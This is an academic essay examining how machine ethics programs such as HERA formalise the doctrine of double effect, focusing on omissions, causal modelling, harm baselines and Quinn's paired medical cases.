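If throwing the switch and refraining are separate action variables, and the but-for test changes one variable at a time, no equation can make throwing the switch save the five and refraining kill them. Such an equation would have the form c2 := f(a1, a2), where a1 is throwing the switch, a2 is refraining, c2 is the death of the five, and 1 means true and 0 means false. The story requires f(1, 0) = 0, because the five survive if the agent throws the switch, and f(0, 1) = 1, because they die if the agent refrains.

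- For throwing to save the five, they must die when the modeller changes a1 from 1 to 0. This leaves both variables at 0, so f(0, 0) must be 1.
- For refraining to kill the five, they must survive when the modeller changes a2 from 1 to 0. This also leaves both variables at 0, so f(0, 0) must be 0.

The function can't have both values, so every equation gives exactly one of the two results. Adding intermediate steps, such as the trolley's position, doesn't change this, because HERA's models have no causal loops and whether the five die still depends only on the actions and the background conditions.

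Both tests therefore depend on a situation in which the agent neither throws the switch nor refrains from throwing it. That isn't one of the agent's options, and it is hard to say what it would be. Under the published equation, the five die in this situation, as if the agent weren't there.

This imaginary situation also affects the verdict in another of Lindner and colleagues' dilemmas, where a boat will sink under its weight unless the crew throws the biggest passenger overboard. If the crew does nothing, the boat sinks and he drowns with the others. Throwing him overboard is therefore not a but-for cause of his death, and double effect permits it.

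One way around the proof is to change both variables together, so that the test compares throwing directly with refraining. This gives the same results as using a single variable. With three or more options, though, the modeller has to choose a default action to compare the others with.

A richer definition of causation can also get around the problem. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock 2013) starts from a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that allows the but-for test to run under certain changed circumstances. With the equation c2 := a2 or not a1, throwing the switch saves the five by the ordinary but-for test. Refraining counts as a cause of their deaths under the Halpern-Pearl definition because, if a1 (throwing) is held at 1, they die when a2 (refraining) is 1 and survive when it is 0. But this result depends on what happens when the agent both throws the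 switch and refrains from throwing it, which is no easier to make sense of than doing neither.

### Ranking worlds by how normal they are

The lamp equations didn't distinguish actions from omissions. Berreby and colleagues object to structural causal models for this reason, because people give the two different causal weight. The objection is right as far as the equations go. HERA treats throwing the switch (a1) and refraining (a2) very differently, but only because a rule keeps a2 out of the equations. A modeller could equally well keep a1 out and write c1 := not a2 and c2 := a2. The predicted deaths would be the same, but refraining would now cause the five deaths and throwing the switch would cause nothing, so the thrower would merely let the one man die.

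Halpern and Hitchcock accept that equations alone are not enough, and add a ranking of possible worlds by how normal they are. Something counts as a cause only if the alternative world used to test it is at least as normal as the actual one. The ranking may leave some pairs of worlds unranked against each other. The earlier version in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* required every pair to be comparable.

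They use the ranking to explain why philosophers disagree about omissions while agreeing on the facts. Suppose a neighbour doesn't water some flowers during hot weather, and the flowers die. Both the heat and the neglect are but-for causes. Those who deny that omissions are ever causes can rank a world where the neighbour waters the flowers as less normal than the actual one, so that the neglect doesn't count as a cause. Those who think omissions are full causes can rank that world as highly as one with cool weather. A third group sees omissions as lesser causes and can give that world a rank between those two. Others think the neglect's status depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers, so a promise to water them would raise the rank of the world where she does.

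The ranking can be applied to the switch using the one-variable encoding. Only two worlds matter, one where the agent throws the switch and one where the agent refrains, so there are four possible rankings.

| Ranking | Does throwing kill the one and save the five? | Does refraining kill the five? |
|---|---|---|
| Refraining is more normal | Yes | No |
| Both are equally normal | Yes | Yes |
| Throwing is more normal | No | Yes |
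| The two can't be compared | No | No |

If refraining is more normal, the results match HERA's published model without needing a second variable or a ban on using it. If the two worlds are equally normal, the ranking does not affect the results. This is an improvement because the modeller states the assumption about inaction instead of hiding it in the choice of variables.

The third row is a problem for double effect. Suppose a railway employee has a duty to divert runaway trolleys onto the side track, and this duty makes throwing the switch the more normal option. If she throws it, she doesn't count as a cause of the one man's death, so the proportionality condition omits it. Halpern and Hitchcock mention a referee's similar worry, that a typical event could never be a cause if its absence would be atypical. They reply that the equations still record every dependence, and that judgements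 about what caused an outcome are meant to be selective. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain whom people blame, but a proportionality test has to count the man's death even if the employee had a duty to throw the switch.

There is good evidence that norms affect how people judge causes. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, participants read about a professor and an administrative assistant who each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her with none when she later needs to write down a message. Only the assistants are allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants' average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 2.2, compared with −1.2 for the assistant, although the outcome depended equally on both. The experiment compared two actions, so it doesn't directly show how people judge omissions. It also measured how people judge causes, which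 may not be how a machine should judge them.

Halpern and Hitchcock point out that this analysis works only if the norm is known before anyone asks about causes. A rule about who may take pens meets this requirement, but "don't cause problems" doesn't, because applying it already requires knowing what causes what. Double effect has the same difficulty when it is used to judge inaction. Its verdict depends on what refraining causes, which depends on how normal refraining is. If "normal" means "morally expected", the modeller must know whether the agent ought to throw the switch before the program can work out whether the agent may leave it alone. A specific prior duty, such as the neighbour's promise, can avoid this circularity, but a bystander at a switch usually has no such duty.

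### Default and deviant values

A modeller can label the values of each variable as default or deviant instead of ranking whole worlds. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* includes these labels in the causal model, alongside the equations. The two approaches are closely related, since a modeller can use the variables' typical values to build a ranking of worlds. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock give default rules for doing this, while keeping the ranking separate from the equations.

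Hitchcock (2007) uses his Principle of Sufficient Reason to identify the networks of variables in which the but-for test is reliable. Roughly, these are networks where nothing deviates from its default unless something else in the network deviates first. Suppose that leaving the switch alone and being alive are both defaults. The link between the switch and the man on the side track then meets the condition, because he stays alive as long as nobody touches the switch. The link between the switch and the five doesn't, because the trolley is already on its way and they die even if the agent leaves the switch alone. The test is therefore reliable for the claim that throwing the switch kills the one man, but not for the claims that it saves the five or that refraining kills them.

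The labels "default" and "deviation" distinguish between the two values of a variable, which the equations cannot do. But the modeller still has to decide which value is the default. Halpern and Hitchcock mention two ways to decide without moral judgements. One treats a system's initial state as the default and any change as a deviation. The other treats the way a system develops when nothing disturbs it as the default, as when a moving body in Newtonian physics keeps moving.

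On the first approach, the five workmen's deaths are deviations that need a cause, because the workmen are alive at the start. On the second, the deaths are the default, because the trolley will kill the workmen if nothing disturbs it.

It can also be unclear which behaviour counts as the omission. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine an action hero who survives a gas attack by holding her breath, and ask whether that is something she does or merely the absence of breathing. The same question arises for the person holding the rope. Labelling a firm grip as the default would make holding on the omission, as letting the grip persist does in a planner.

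### Production and dependence

There is no agreed theory of causation, so a modeller can't avoid these choices by adopting the correct one. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, finds that none of the main accounts fully reduces causation to something else, though some help to distinguish several useful concepts. Hall, in *2 concepts of causation*, argues that there are two concepts, dependence and production. An effect depends on a cause if it wouldn't have happened without that cause. A cause produces an effect if it brings the effect about through a continuous chain of events in space and time. Omissions can be causes in the first sense but not the second.

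Under this distinction, when an agent leaves the switch alone, the five deaths depend on the agent's inaction, but the trolley produces them. If the agent throws the switch, a chain of events runs from the lever to the trolley to the man on the side track, so the agent produces his death. Structural equations describe only dependence, so a program would need more information to trace production. The event calculus comes closer to providing it, through its causal chains of events and fluents.

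However, a program can't simply replace dependence with production. No chain of events runs from the switch to the five men's survival. They survive because the trolley doesn't reach them, so their survival depends on throwing the switch but isn't produced by it. If only production counts, the total includes the one death but not the five lives saved, so throwing the switch scores −1 and double effect forbids it.

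Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, accepts both halves of this result, arguing that neither preventers nor omissions are causes. In his example, he doesn't cause a window across the road to stay unbroken by not throwing a rock at it, because his theory requires physical processes to link causes to their effects. This position is consistent, but a double-effect program built on it could never count a rescue as a good effect if the rescue worked by keeping a danger away.

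A programmer might instead count harms only when the agent produces them, and benefits whenever they depend on the agent. In the switch case, throwing the switch would then score +4, as in HERA's published model. Refraining would score +1, because the one man's survival depends on it and the agent produces no deaths. Both options would therefore pass the proportionality condition, whereas in the published model refraining scores 0 and fails it. But the programmer would need a moral argument for treating harms and benefits differently, since neither concept of causation requires it. The rule would also exclude harms from some actions that look like killing. If a man is falling and his enemy pulls away the net that would have caught him, the fall produces the death, which only depends on the enemy's action, so the program would not count the death as a harm the enemy caused.

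## Choosing the baseline against which harm is measured

Double effect weighs bad effects against good ones, so a program has to work out how much worse off an option leaves somebody compared with some baseline. If a surgeon amputates an infected leg to save a patient's life, the patient is worse off than he was last week but better off than he would be without the operation. The planner of Lindner and colleagues always compared outcomes with those of the empty plan. Some definitions of harm from statistics and machine learning let the modeller choose the baseline.

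### A default action

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall had the agent not performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this account into a formula for structural causal models. The philosophical account doesn't specify what the agent would have done instead, so they add a default action. For a finite list of outcomes, the harm is:

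```
h(a, x, y; M) = sum over y* of
                P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y; M) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))
```

- *a* is the action the agent took, and *ā* is the default action.
- *x* is the context, meaning the facts that the action can't affect.
- *y* is the actual outcome, and *y\** is an outcome that the default action might have had.
- *M* is the causal model.
- P(*Y*_*ā* = *y\** | *a*, *x*, *y*; *M*) is the probability that the default action would have led to *y\**, given what actually happened.
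- *U* is the utility for the person affected.
- The maximum with 0 leaves out the cases where the person would have been no better off under the default.

The default action appears twice in the formula, in the probability of each alternative outcome and in that outcome's utility. Reversing the subtraction gives the formula for benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the action's expected utility minus the default's. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise defines the harm of an AI system's decision relative to a baseline decision.

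Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, because anyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10%, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered without treatment.

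The golf-club case tests how the formula handles omissions. Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would have been better off with them, so the philosophical account seems to imply that she harmed him, even though she only failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues set the default to not giving the clubs, because Alice has no obligation to give them. If having clubs is worth 1 to Bob and not having them is worth 0, the harm is max(0, 0 − 0) = 0.

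The default action, like the planner's empty plan, can never be harmful when it is its own baseline. If Alice is instead a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, Richens and colleagues make handing them over the default, so the harm of keeping them is max(0, 1 − 0) = 1.

They treat medical cases the same way. The table gives the defaults they choose and the resulting amounts of harm in their model of the two treatments.

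| Case | Default action | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor ignores a guideline to give treatment 1, and the untreated patient dies | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| A passer-by with no duty of care doesn't treat the patient, who dies | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor follows a guideline to give treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction | No treatment | 0.5 |

The first two cases involve the same omission and the same death, and only the default differs.

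### A default utility

The third case is harder for the formula. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that if the default for doctors is to follow the guideline, then a doctor who follows it can't harm anyone, even when the drug kills the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and that the natural one here is no treatment. This works, but it means using different defaults for the two doctors, because whichever action is the default can't count as harmful. A single default action would therefore miss either the harm of giving treatment or the harm of withholding it.

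Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility *d*, a level of well-being below which a person can count as harmed. An action harms someone if it meets the first two of these conditions, and strictly harms them if it meets all three:

- H1: the actual outcome has a utility below *d*.
- H2: the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
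- H3: the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse.

In the golf-club case, the baseline *d* is the utility of having no clubs, since nothing in the story entitles the recipient to expect any. H1 then fails, so there is no harm. But if he is a professional golfer's caddie and has received a new set every season, *d* rises to the utility of having clubs, and keeping the clubs from him becomes harmful.

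Suppose a doctor withholds a cure and the patient dies. Let death be worth 0 and recovery 1. If *d* is 1, withholding the cure meets all three conditions, so the doctor strictly harms the patient, but if *d* is 0, H1 fails and the doctor does not harm the patient. Setting *d* to 1 also gives the right verdict on a drug that kills a patient who would otherwise have recovered, so a single default utility can cover both cases, whereas a single default action can't.

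Whether an act counts as strict harm also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence, injuring its driver Bob, because it would otherwise hit a stationary car and injure him more severely. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harms him but doesn't strictly harm him, because not intervening would have been worse. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the modeller adds alerting him as a third option, the car strictly harms him.

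*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures harm by taking the lower of the default utility *d* and the utility of the alternative outcome, then subtracting the utility of the actual outcome. If several alternatives qualify, the largest result counts. Suppose the default is the $20 tip a waiter can expect, but the diner has only $5. Leaving $5 does no harm, since she couldn't have left more, while leaving $1 does $4 worth of harm.

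Richens and colleagues object that a default utility counts too many omissions as harm. Suppose Eve robs Bob, but would not have dared if he had been holding one of Alice's golf clubs. For the robbery to count as harm, *d* must be higher than Bob's utility after it. But then Alice's decision to keep her clubs also meets H1 and H2, so she counts as harming him too. This is a serious problem for a double-effect program that should distinguish doing harm from allowing it. The default utility is Bob's, so it is the same whether the program is evaluating Eve or Alice, whereas a default action can differ between agents.

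Beckers and colleagues object to using no treatment as the default because a doctor who treats nobody then harms nobody. They add that leaving patients untreated would then be preferable to treatment 2. That follows if the aim is only to minimise harm, but Richens and colleagues maximise utility minus λ times the harm, where λ sets how much the agent dislikes causing harm. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so no treatment scores higher only if λ is above 3. λ could well be that high, since Richens and colleagues use values of 10 and 100 in an example about drug doses, where they consider a relatively large λ appropriate.

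### Five candidate baselines

A modeller could compare an option with any of these:

- **The agent does nothing.** *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) measures how much releasing an AI system's prediction raises the odds of a harmful event, compared with withholding it. The paper notes that this assumes withholding is the cautious option, and that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a related baseline, ranking actions by a feature such as severity and comparing the more drastic with the milder. If medication is the reference, withholding surgery from someone who needs it never counts as harm.
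- **The agent is absent.** Someone else may then do the job. Beckers and colleagues imagine an AI system that overlooks an operable brain tumour, so that the patient dies. The family compares this with what a human would have found, while the hospital says that using the system is the best policy and accepts comparisons only with other outcomes under that policy.
- **The present course continues.** Richens and colleagues describe an AI assistant that manages Alice's investment, and use leaving the investment unchanged as the default. A loss that the market would have caused anyway is then not a harm by the assistant.
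- **The agent does its duty.** The pre-paid golf clubs and the clinical guideline are examples. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour by AI agents, lists inaction and missed opportunities among real-world harms, under the heading of an agent's failure to perform its intended function. These are harms only by comparison with an agent that does its job.
- **The agent takes the best alternative.** Each option is compared with the best of the others. The definition of Beckers and colleagues works in much the same way, except that the default utility limits how much anyone can claim.

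Doing nothing often leaves the present course of events unchanged, but that course depends on the scenario. *OMIT the Action* (2026) tests AI models with 218 pairs of mirrored scenarios. In the first version of one pair, a deer is put down only if the agent acts. In the second, a friend will put it down unless the agent stops him. Measured against the present course, the deer's death is a change only in the first version. The benchmark counts a model as biased towards omission if it recommends inaction in both versions, even though the deer then lives in the first and dies in the second.

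### One ventilator and three patients

Suppose a program controls the only ventilator on a hospital ward. Patient A is using it and needs it for ten more days. Patient B needs it now for five days, and patient C will need it for the five days after that. Anyone who doesn't get the ventilator when they need it will die. The program can keep the ventilator with A or move it to B and then C.

Two more details affect the baselines. The ventilator switches itself off unless the program renews the session every hour. If the program weren't there, a nurse would run the ventilator and leave A on it.

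Let each survival be worth 1 and each death 0. For each patient, a loss compared with the baseline is a harm and a gain is a benefit. The table shows total benefit minus total harm.

| Baseline | Who survives in the baseline | Moving the ventilator | Keeping it with A | How moving it affects A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program does nothing | Nobody | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Ceases to help |
| The program is absent | A | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | Harms |
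| The present course continues | A | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | Harms |
| Duty to the patient already on the ventilator | A | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | Harms |
| Duty to save the most lives | B and C | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | Ceases to help |
| Best alternative | A when judging the move, B and C when judging keeping it | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | Harms |

The first row depends on the hourly renewal. If the ventilator ran on without it, A would survive when the program did nothing, and moving the ventilator would count as harming A. As with the grip on the rope, whether the agent does harm or stops providing help depends on a technical detail. The second row depends on the nurse. If she would have given the ventilator to B and C, keeping it with A would harm two people. If there were no nurse, the second row would match the first.

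In every row with a single baseline, moving the ventilator scores 1 more than keeping it, because moving it saves one more life and changing the baseline shifts both scores by the same amount. A program that chooses the option with the highest total will therefore move the ventilator whichever baseline the modeller picks.

The baseline does matter if an option has to pass a threshold. HERA's version of double effect requires a total above 0. Keeping the ventilator with A passes this test only when the baseline is doing nothing. Moving it passes in every row except the one with a duty to save the most lives. In that row, moving the ventilator is the baseline, so it scores 0 even though the duty requires it. If the requirement is lowered to "at least 0", moving the ventilator is permissible in every row.

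The baseline also matters if harms count for more than benefits. Suppose each unit of harm counts three times as much as a unit of benefit. In the three rows where A alone survives in the baseline, moving the ventilator scores 2 − 3 = −1 and keeping it still scores 0, so the program should keep it with A. If the baseline is doing nothing, moving it still scores 2 and keeping it scores 1. Moving it also scores higher in the last two rows.

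### Extra weight for harm

One way to include the distinction between doing and allowing harm in a calculation is to count harms more heavily. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses utilities that treat killing a patient with an experimental drug as worse than continuing the standard treatment and failing to prevent a death. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil object that such utilities can lead to absurd choices. In their example, a player of Russian roulette must choose between a 1-in-6 and a 1-in-7 chance of death. If a life saved by choosing the 1-in-7 chance counts half as much as one saved by choosing the 1-in-6 chance, the calculation favors the 1-in-6 chance, which is more dangerous.

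Koch and colleagues answer with the example of a judge who can release a defendant or impose cash bail. With the same numbers, 83% of defendants avoid rearrest if released and 86% if given bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% and causes one for 12% who would have avoided it if released. A judge could reasonably choose release, because coercion by the state needs a stronger justification. Koch and colleagues also prove that preferences of this kind satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided they cover what would have happened under every option as well as what did happen.

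This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't help a modeller pick the baseline. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and the extra weight seems sensible only in the second, because there we have a reason to treat release as the baseline.

A baseline that keeps changing causes a different problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, consider doctors who compare each new tuberculosis treatment with the current standard of care and adopt it if it benefits at least as many patients as it harms. These are the outcomes in their invented example:

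| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 recover without side effects |

Extensive resistance is worse than multidrug resistance, which is worse than latent tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of the patients better off than no treatment, so they become the baseline. Weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones, so these become the new baseline. But at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A program that updated its baseline after every improvement would harm most of its patients relative to its original baseline of no treatment.

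Keeping the baseline fixed prevents this cycle, because each treatment then gets a single score. Sawant and Stensrud instead recommend comparing average utilities, which also gives a consistent ranking. But the average doesn't show whether a patient was harmed or merely not helped, so it isn't enough on its own for a double-effect program that uses this distinction.

### Putting the moral answer into the input

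The strongest objection to a duty-based baseline is that it assumes what the program is supposed to work out. Richens and colleagues need to know that Alice owes Bob no golf clubs before they can calculate that keeping them does him no harm. Rankings of worlds by normality can be circular in the same way. In the ventilator case, the two duties give opposite answers about who is harmed, and each answer just repeats the duty the modeller chose.

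A defender can reply that every baseline contains a moral assumption. Using inaction as the baseline assumes that nobody has a claim to be helped. Using the present course favours whoever already has the ventilator, and using the best alternative treats everyone as entitled to complain whenever another option would have been better for them.

Even a baseline that sounds purely factual may need interpretation. Beckers and colleagues discuss a hospital that could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Their default is that all six people continue in their current state of health, and they conclude that leaving Billy alone harms no one. But the five patients are currently alive, so if the default is their present level of health, their deaths fall below it. Killing Billy would have prevented those deaths, so by H1 and H2 the hospital harms all five by sparing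 him. The conclusion that no one is harmed requires "current state" to mean that the patients' illnesses run their course.

The reply is right that no baseline is neutral, but using a duty as an input is less circular when the duty comes from outside the case. Bob's receipt shows that the clerk owes him the clubs, and a clinical guideline sets out what the doctor should have prescribed. The formula can then add something new, such as the 0.6 probability that the missing treatment would have saved the patient. But unless the hospital has already adopted a rule for allocating the ventilator, no such document settles who should have it, and a duty-based baseline can't help decide between A and the other two patients. People who disagree about the ethics can at least agree on what the do-nothing baseline is, since an engineer can check what the ventilator does when the program sends no command.

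## Applying the double-effect conditions to an omission

Measuring how much harm an omission does tests only the proportionality condition. Comparing two cases in which the harm is the same and nobody acts to cause it helps test the other conditions. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) describes such a pair from Warren Quinn. In both cases, there are too few resources to investigate a new, life-threatening disease and also treat everyone who has it.

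- Direction of Resources: the doctors treat the patients who are easiest to cure and leave the stubborn cases untreated.
- Guinea Pig: the doctors leave the stubborn cases untreated in order to learn more about the disease.

A student's summary of Quinn's paper, *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (2010), adds that the doctors expect to do the same amount of long-term good in both cases, and that the untreated patients neither know about the decision nor agree to it. Guinea Pig still seems harder to justify. Double effect is supposed to explain why, since a ban on killing can't distinguish two cases in which the doctors let the patients die.

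### Is refraining neutral?

HERA, the planner and the model of Bonnemains and colleagues all treat doing nothing as morally neutral in itself. Roughley held that the first condition must concern the act as the agent's intention describes it, and this matters even more for an omission, which may involve no bodily movement. The same omission can sound neutral when described as "withholding treatment" but not when described as "neglecting a patient". Roughley also points out that an action can amount to breaking a promise without causing the breach as a separate effect, and the same is true of omissions. A doctor who promised to treat someone and doesn't has broken her promise even if the patient recovers, and a model that rates only effects would leave out the breach.

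Either fixed rating for withholding treatment causes a problem. If it is always neutral, the first condition can never rule out an omission. If it is always bad, Direction of Resources fails the first condition, although the doctrine is supposed to permit it. The modeller could use a narrower description, such as "withholding treatment that nobody else needs", but that would build most of the verdict into the description.

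### Intending a death and accepting it

Both groups of doctors refrain in Clarke's sense, because they choose not to treat the stubborn cases and know that they could. A program that checks only whether the omission was deliberate will treat the two groups alike, so it also has to check what the omission was for. Roughley argues that an agent who foresees a bad result opts for the whole package, including the parts she would rather avoid, but aims at only some parts and accepts the rest.

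One way to find out which parts an agent aims at is to change the facts and see whether the plan changes. Suppose a second shipment of medicine arrives. The doctors in Direction of Resources would give it to the stubborn cases, while those in Guinea Pig would still withhold it, because treating the patients would end the study. If the untreated patients recovered on their own instead, only the doctors in Guinea Pig would lose something they wanted, which is their data. A program with a model of the agent's plan could run both variations.

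Few of the programs can represent such a plan for an omission. HERA lets an agent intend only what the chosen action influences, and refraining influences nothing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's separate operator for intention could record that the doctors want the illness to continue, but their double-effect predicate applies only to actions.

HERA also requires the agent to intend something good. Sharifzadeh (2022), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and Medical Ethics*, suggests requiring only that the agent does not intend the bad effect. He imagines a man who stops a suicide bomber only to collect a reward, and thinks the act should be permissible. For omissions, this change would let an indifferent bystander who wants neither the death nor anything good that comes of it pass the intention condition. The proportionality condition would then have to rule out his omission.

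### Can an absence be a means?

In both of Quinn's examples, leaving the stubborn cases untreated is useful to the doctors, so an omission can be a means. But the means condition forbids only bad means. In Direction of Resources, the omission frees medicine for the doctors to use, and the patients' deaths contribute nothing. In Guinea Pig, the doctors use the patients' continuing illness, which is a bad means.

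Strictly speaking, they don't need anyone to die. Fischer and colleagues describe a similar problem, raised by Jonathan Bennett, about a terror bomber who kills civilians to demoralise the enemy. The bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends, so perhaps their actual deaths are a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the usual reply is that the deaths are too close to what the bomber intends to count as a side effect. Nobody has said clearly how close an effect must be for this reply to apply.

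Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoids the problem by changing the test. His version counts against any choice in which the agent intends to affect people in a way that harms them, whether or not the agent intends the harm. In Guinea Pig, the doctors want the patients to stay ill under observation, and staying ill kills them. In Direction of Resources, the doctors have no use for the patients with stubborn cases and could carry out the same plan if those patients didn't exist.

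Quinn explains the difference by saying that the doctors in Guinea Pig treat their patients as available for the doctors' purposes, when people should serve a goal that harms them this much only if they volunteer. Fischer and colleagues reply that the patients in Direction of Resources didn't consent either, so an appeal to consent counts against both decisions. That weakens Quinn's explanation, but his test still separates the two cases. Their other objections affect the test itself. If a terror bomber aims at a school and hits a hospital by mistake, the pupils she targeted are unharmed, so Quinn's test puts her in the less serious category. This seems wrong, so a program should probably test what an agent planned as well as what happened.

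### Is the bar the same for allowing harm?

The good effect has to be large enough to justify the harm, so a factory owner who poisons a river to increase his profits can't defend himself by saying that he only foresaw the deaths. Shelly Kagan doubts that one standard of "large enough" can work, and Woollard adapts two of his cases in *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist*. In the first, a homeowner uses a smoke bomb against mosquitoes, which pollutes a river and kills an elderly man in the next town. In the second, the smoke bomb is harmless, but the money spent on it could have bought a filter for the man's water, and he dies without one.

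In both cases the man dies, the homeowner doesn't intend his death, and preventing it would have meant putting up with mosquitoes. Yet using the smoke bomb seems impermissible in the first case and permissible in the second. Kagan takes this as a problem for double effect. Woollard concludes that double effect needs the distinction between doing and allowing harm, so that doing harm requires a stronger justification than allowing it.

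She argues that the reverse is also true. In her version of Quinn's pair, 3,000 people have a disease that doctors could treat with a 95% chance of success. Leaving them untreated raises the chance of curing 100,000 other people from 10% to 95%, in one case by freeing resources for research and in the other by letting the doctors learn from watching the 3,000 deteriorate. The numbers are identical and both cases involve only allowing harm, so no proportionality threshold can distinguish them.

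### Quinn's pair as equations

In a small version of the pair, one patient needs all of the medicine and will die without it. In Direction of Resources, a nurse gives any unused medicine to five other patients, who recover. In Guinea Pig, the unused medicine expires, but the doctor learns enough from the untreated patient to save five people later. The doctor can treat the patient or refrain. Written in HERA's style, the equations are:

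```
Direction of Resources          Guinea Pig

ill    := not treat             ill    := not treat
dies   := ill                   dies   := ill
saved  := not treat             learn  := ill
                                saved  := learn
```

Under HERA's rule, "refrain" appears in no equation, so refraining causes nothing in either case. The double-effect conditions of Lindner and colleagues therefore apply to an empty list of direct consequences in both cases. The doctor's intentions are also the same, because all an agent can intend by refraining is to refrain.

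The conditions receive the same input in both cases, so they must return the same verdict, whether the modeller reads HERA's treatment of refraining as "not applicable", "permissible" or "forbidden". The equations do contain the morally important difference, which is that the five are saved by way of the illness only in Guinea Pig. But the program doesn't use this difference, because the illness isn't a consequence of the option being evaluated.

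The modeller can fix this by treating refraining as "not treat" and testing it by changing "treat" to true. Withholding the medicine then causes the illness, the death and the saving of the five in both cases. The doctor in Direction of Resources intends only to save the five, while the one in Guinea Pig also intends the illness and what she learns from it. These are the results for withholding the medicine:

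| Condition | Direction of Resources | Guinea Pig, only death rated bad | Guinea Pig, illness also rated bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act is not bad in itself | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The agent intends nothing bad | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The agent intends something good | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Nothing bad is a means to the good | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The good outweighs the bad | Passes | Passes | Passes |

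The model must therefore assign consequences to refraining, but that is not enough. If the modeller rates only the death as bad, Guinea Pig passes every condition, because the five would be saved even if the patient survived the illness. This is the problem of closeness again, and rating untreated illness as bad solves it here. Quinn's test also works without that rating if the program checks whether anything the agent intends for a person leads to that person's harm. The doctor intends the illness, which causes the death.

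### Where the asymmetry comes from

HERA's difficulty with Quinn's pair is one instance of a wider problem. Many of the programs judge actions more strictly than omissions, and the following argument suggests that this strictness doesn't come from double effect:

1. The program applies the double-effect conditions only to actions, or only to the consequences of actions.
2. Not acting is missing from the options, has no consequences, or passes automatically.
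3. So if an agent could bring about the same death, for the same purpose, either by acting or by not acting, the program can condemn only the action.
4. The conditions concern the nature of the act, intention, means and proportionality. None of them treats harm as less serious because the agent let it happen.
5. The difference in verdict therefore comes from the list of options and the rules about inaction, not from double effect.
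6. Treating harm through action as harder to justify than harm through inaction is a rough version of the distinction between doing and allowing. The program therefore presupposes that distinction.

The first two premises hold for HERA, for the predicate of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, and for the 2015 program of Berreby and colleagues, with or without the option of taking no action. They don't hold for the model of Bonnemains and colleagues, under which doing nothing can be impermissible, or for the planner's version of double effect, which rules out doing nothing when the final total is too low. The sixth premise includes the word "rough" because the programs distinguish only between acting and not acting, and some actions may merely allow something to happen, as when pulling out a plug allows water to drain.

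Woollard writes that philosophers, too, normally argue for double effect while tacitly assuming that doing harm is worse than allowing it. For example, the standard trolley cases weigh one life against five. Hardly anyone uses one against two, because philosophers already assume that killing one person to save two would be wrong even if the death were a side effect. A program that reproduces the usual verdicts on the usual cases may therefore reflect the same assumption.

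### An exception to a ban on causing harm

A defender of these programs can reject the fourth premise on the grounds that double effect was perhaps only ever about actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests how the doctrine may have come to look like a single principle. An absolute ban on causing a person's death would also forbid killing in self-defence and performing an operation that might kill the patient, but such acts can be permissible if morality forbids only causing death intentionally. On this view, double effect is an exception to a ban on causing death. Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, likewise states the classic principle as a defence for someone who starts a chain of causes leading to something evil. An agent who starts no such chain does not need that defence.

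In an example from Alison McIntyre that fits this view, a terrorist will shoot five people unless you kill one, and you refuse. Lyons (2005), in *In Incognito*, agrees with her that nobody needs double effect to justify the refusal, because the terrorist alone is responsible for the five deaths. HERA's "not applicable" would be the right answer here.

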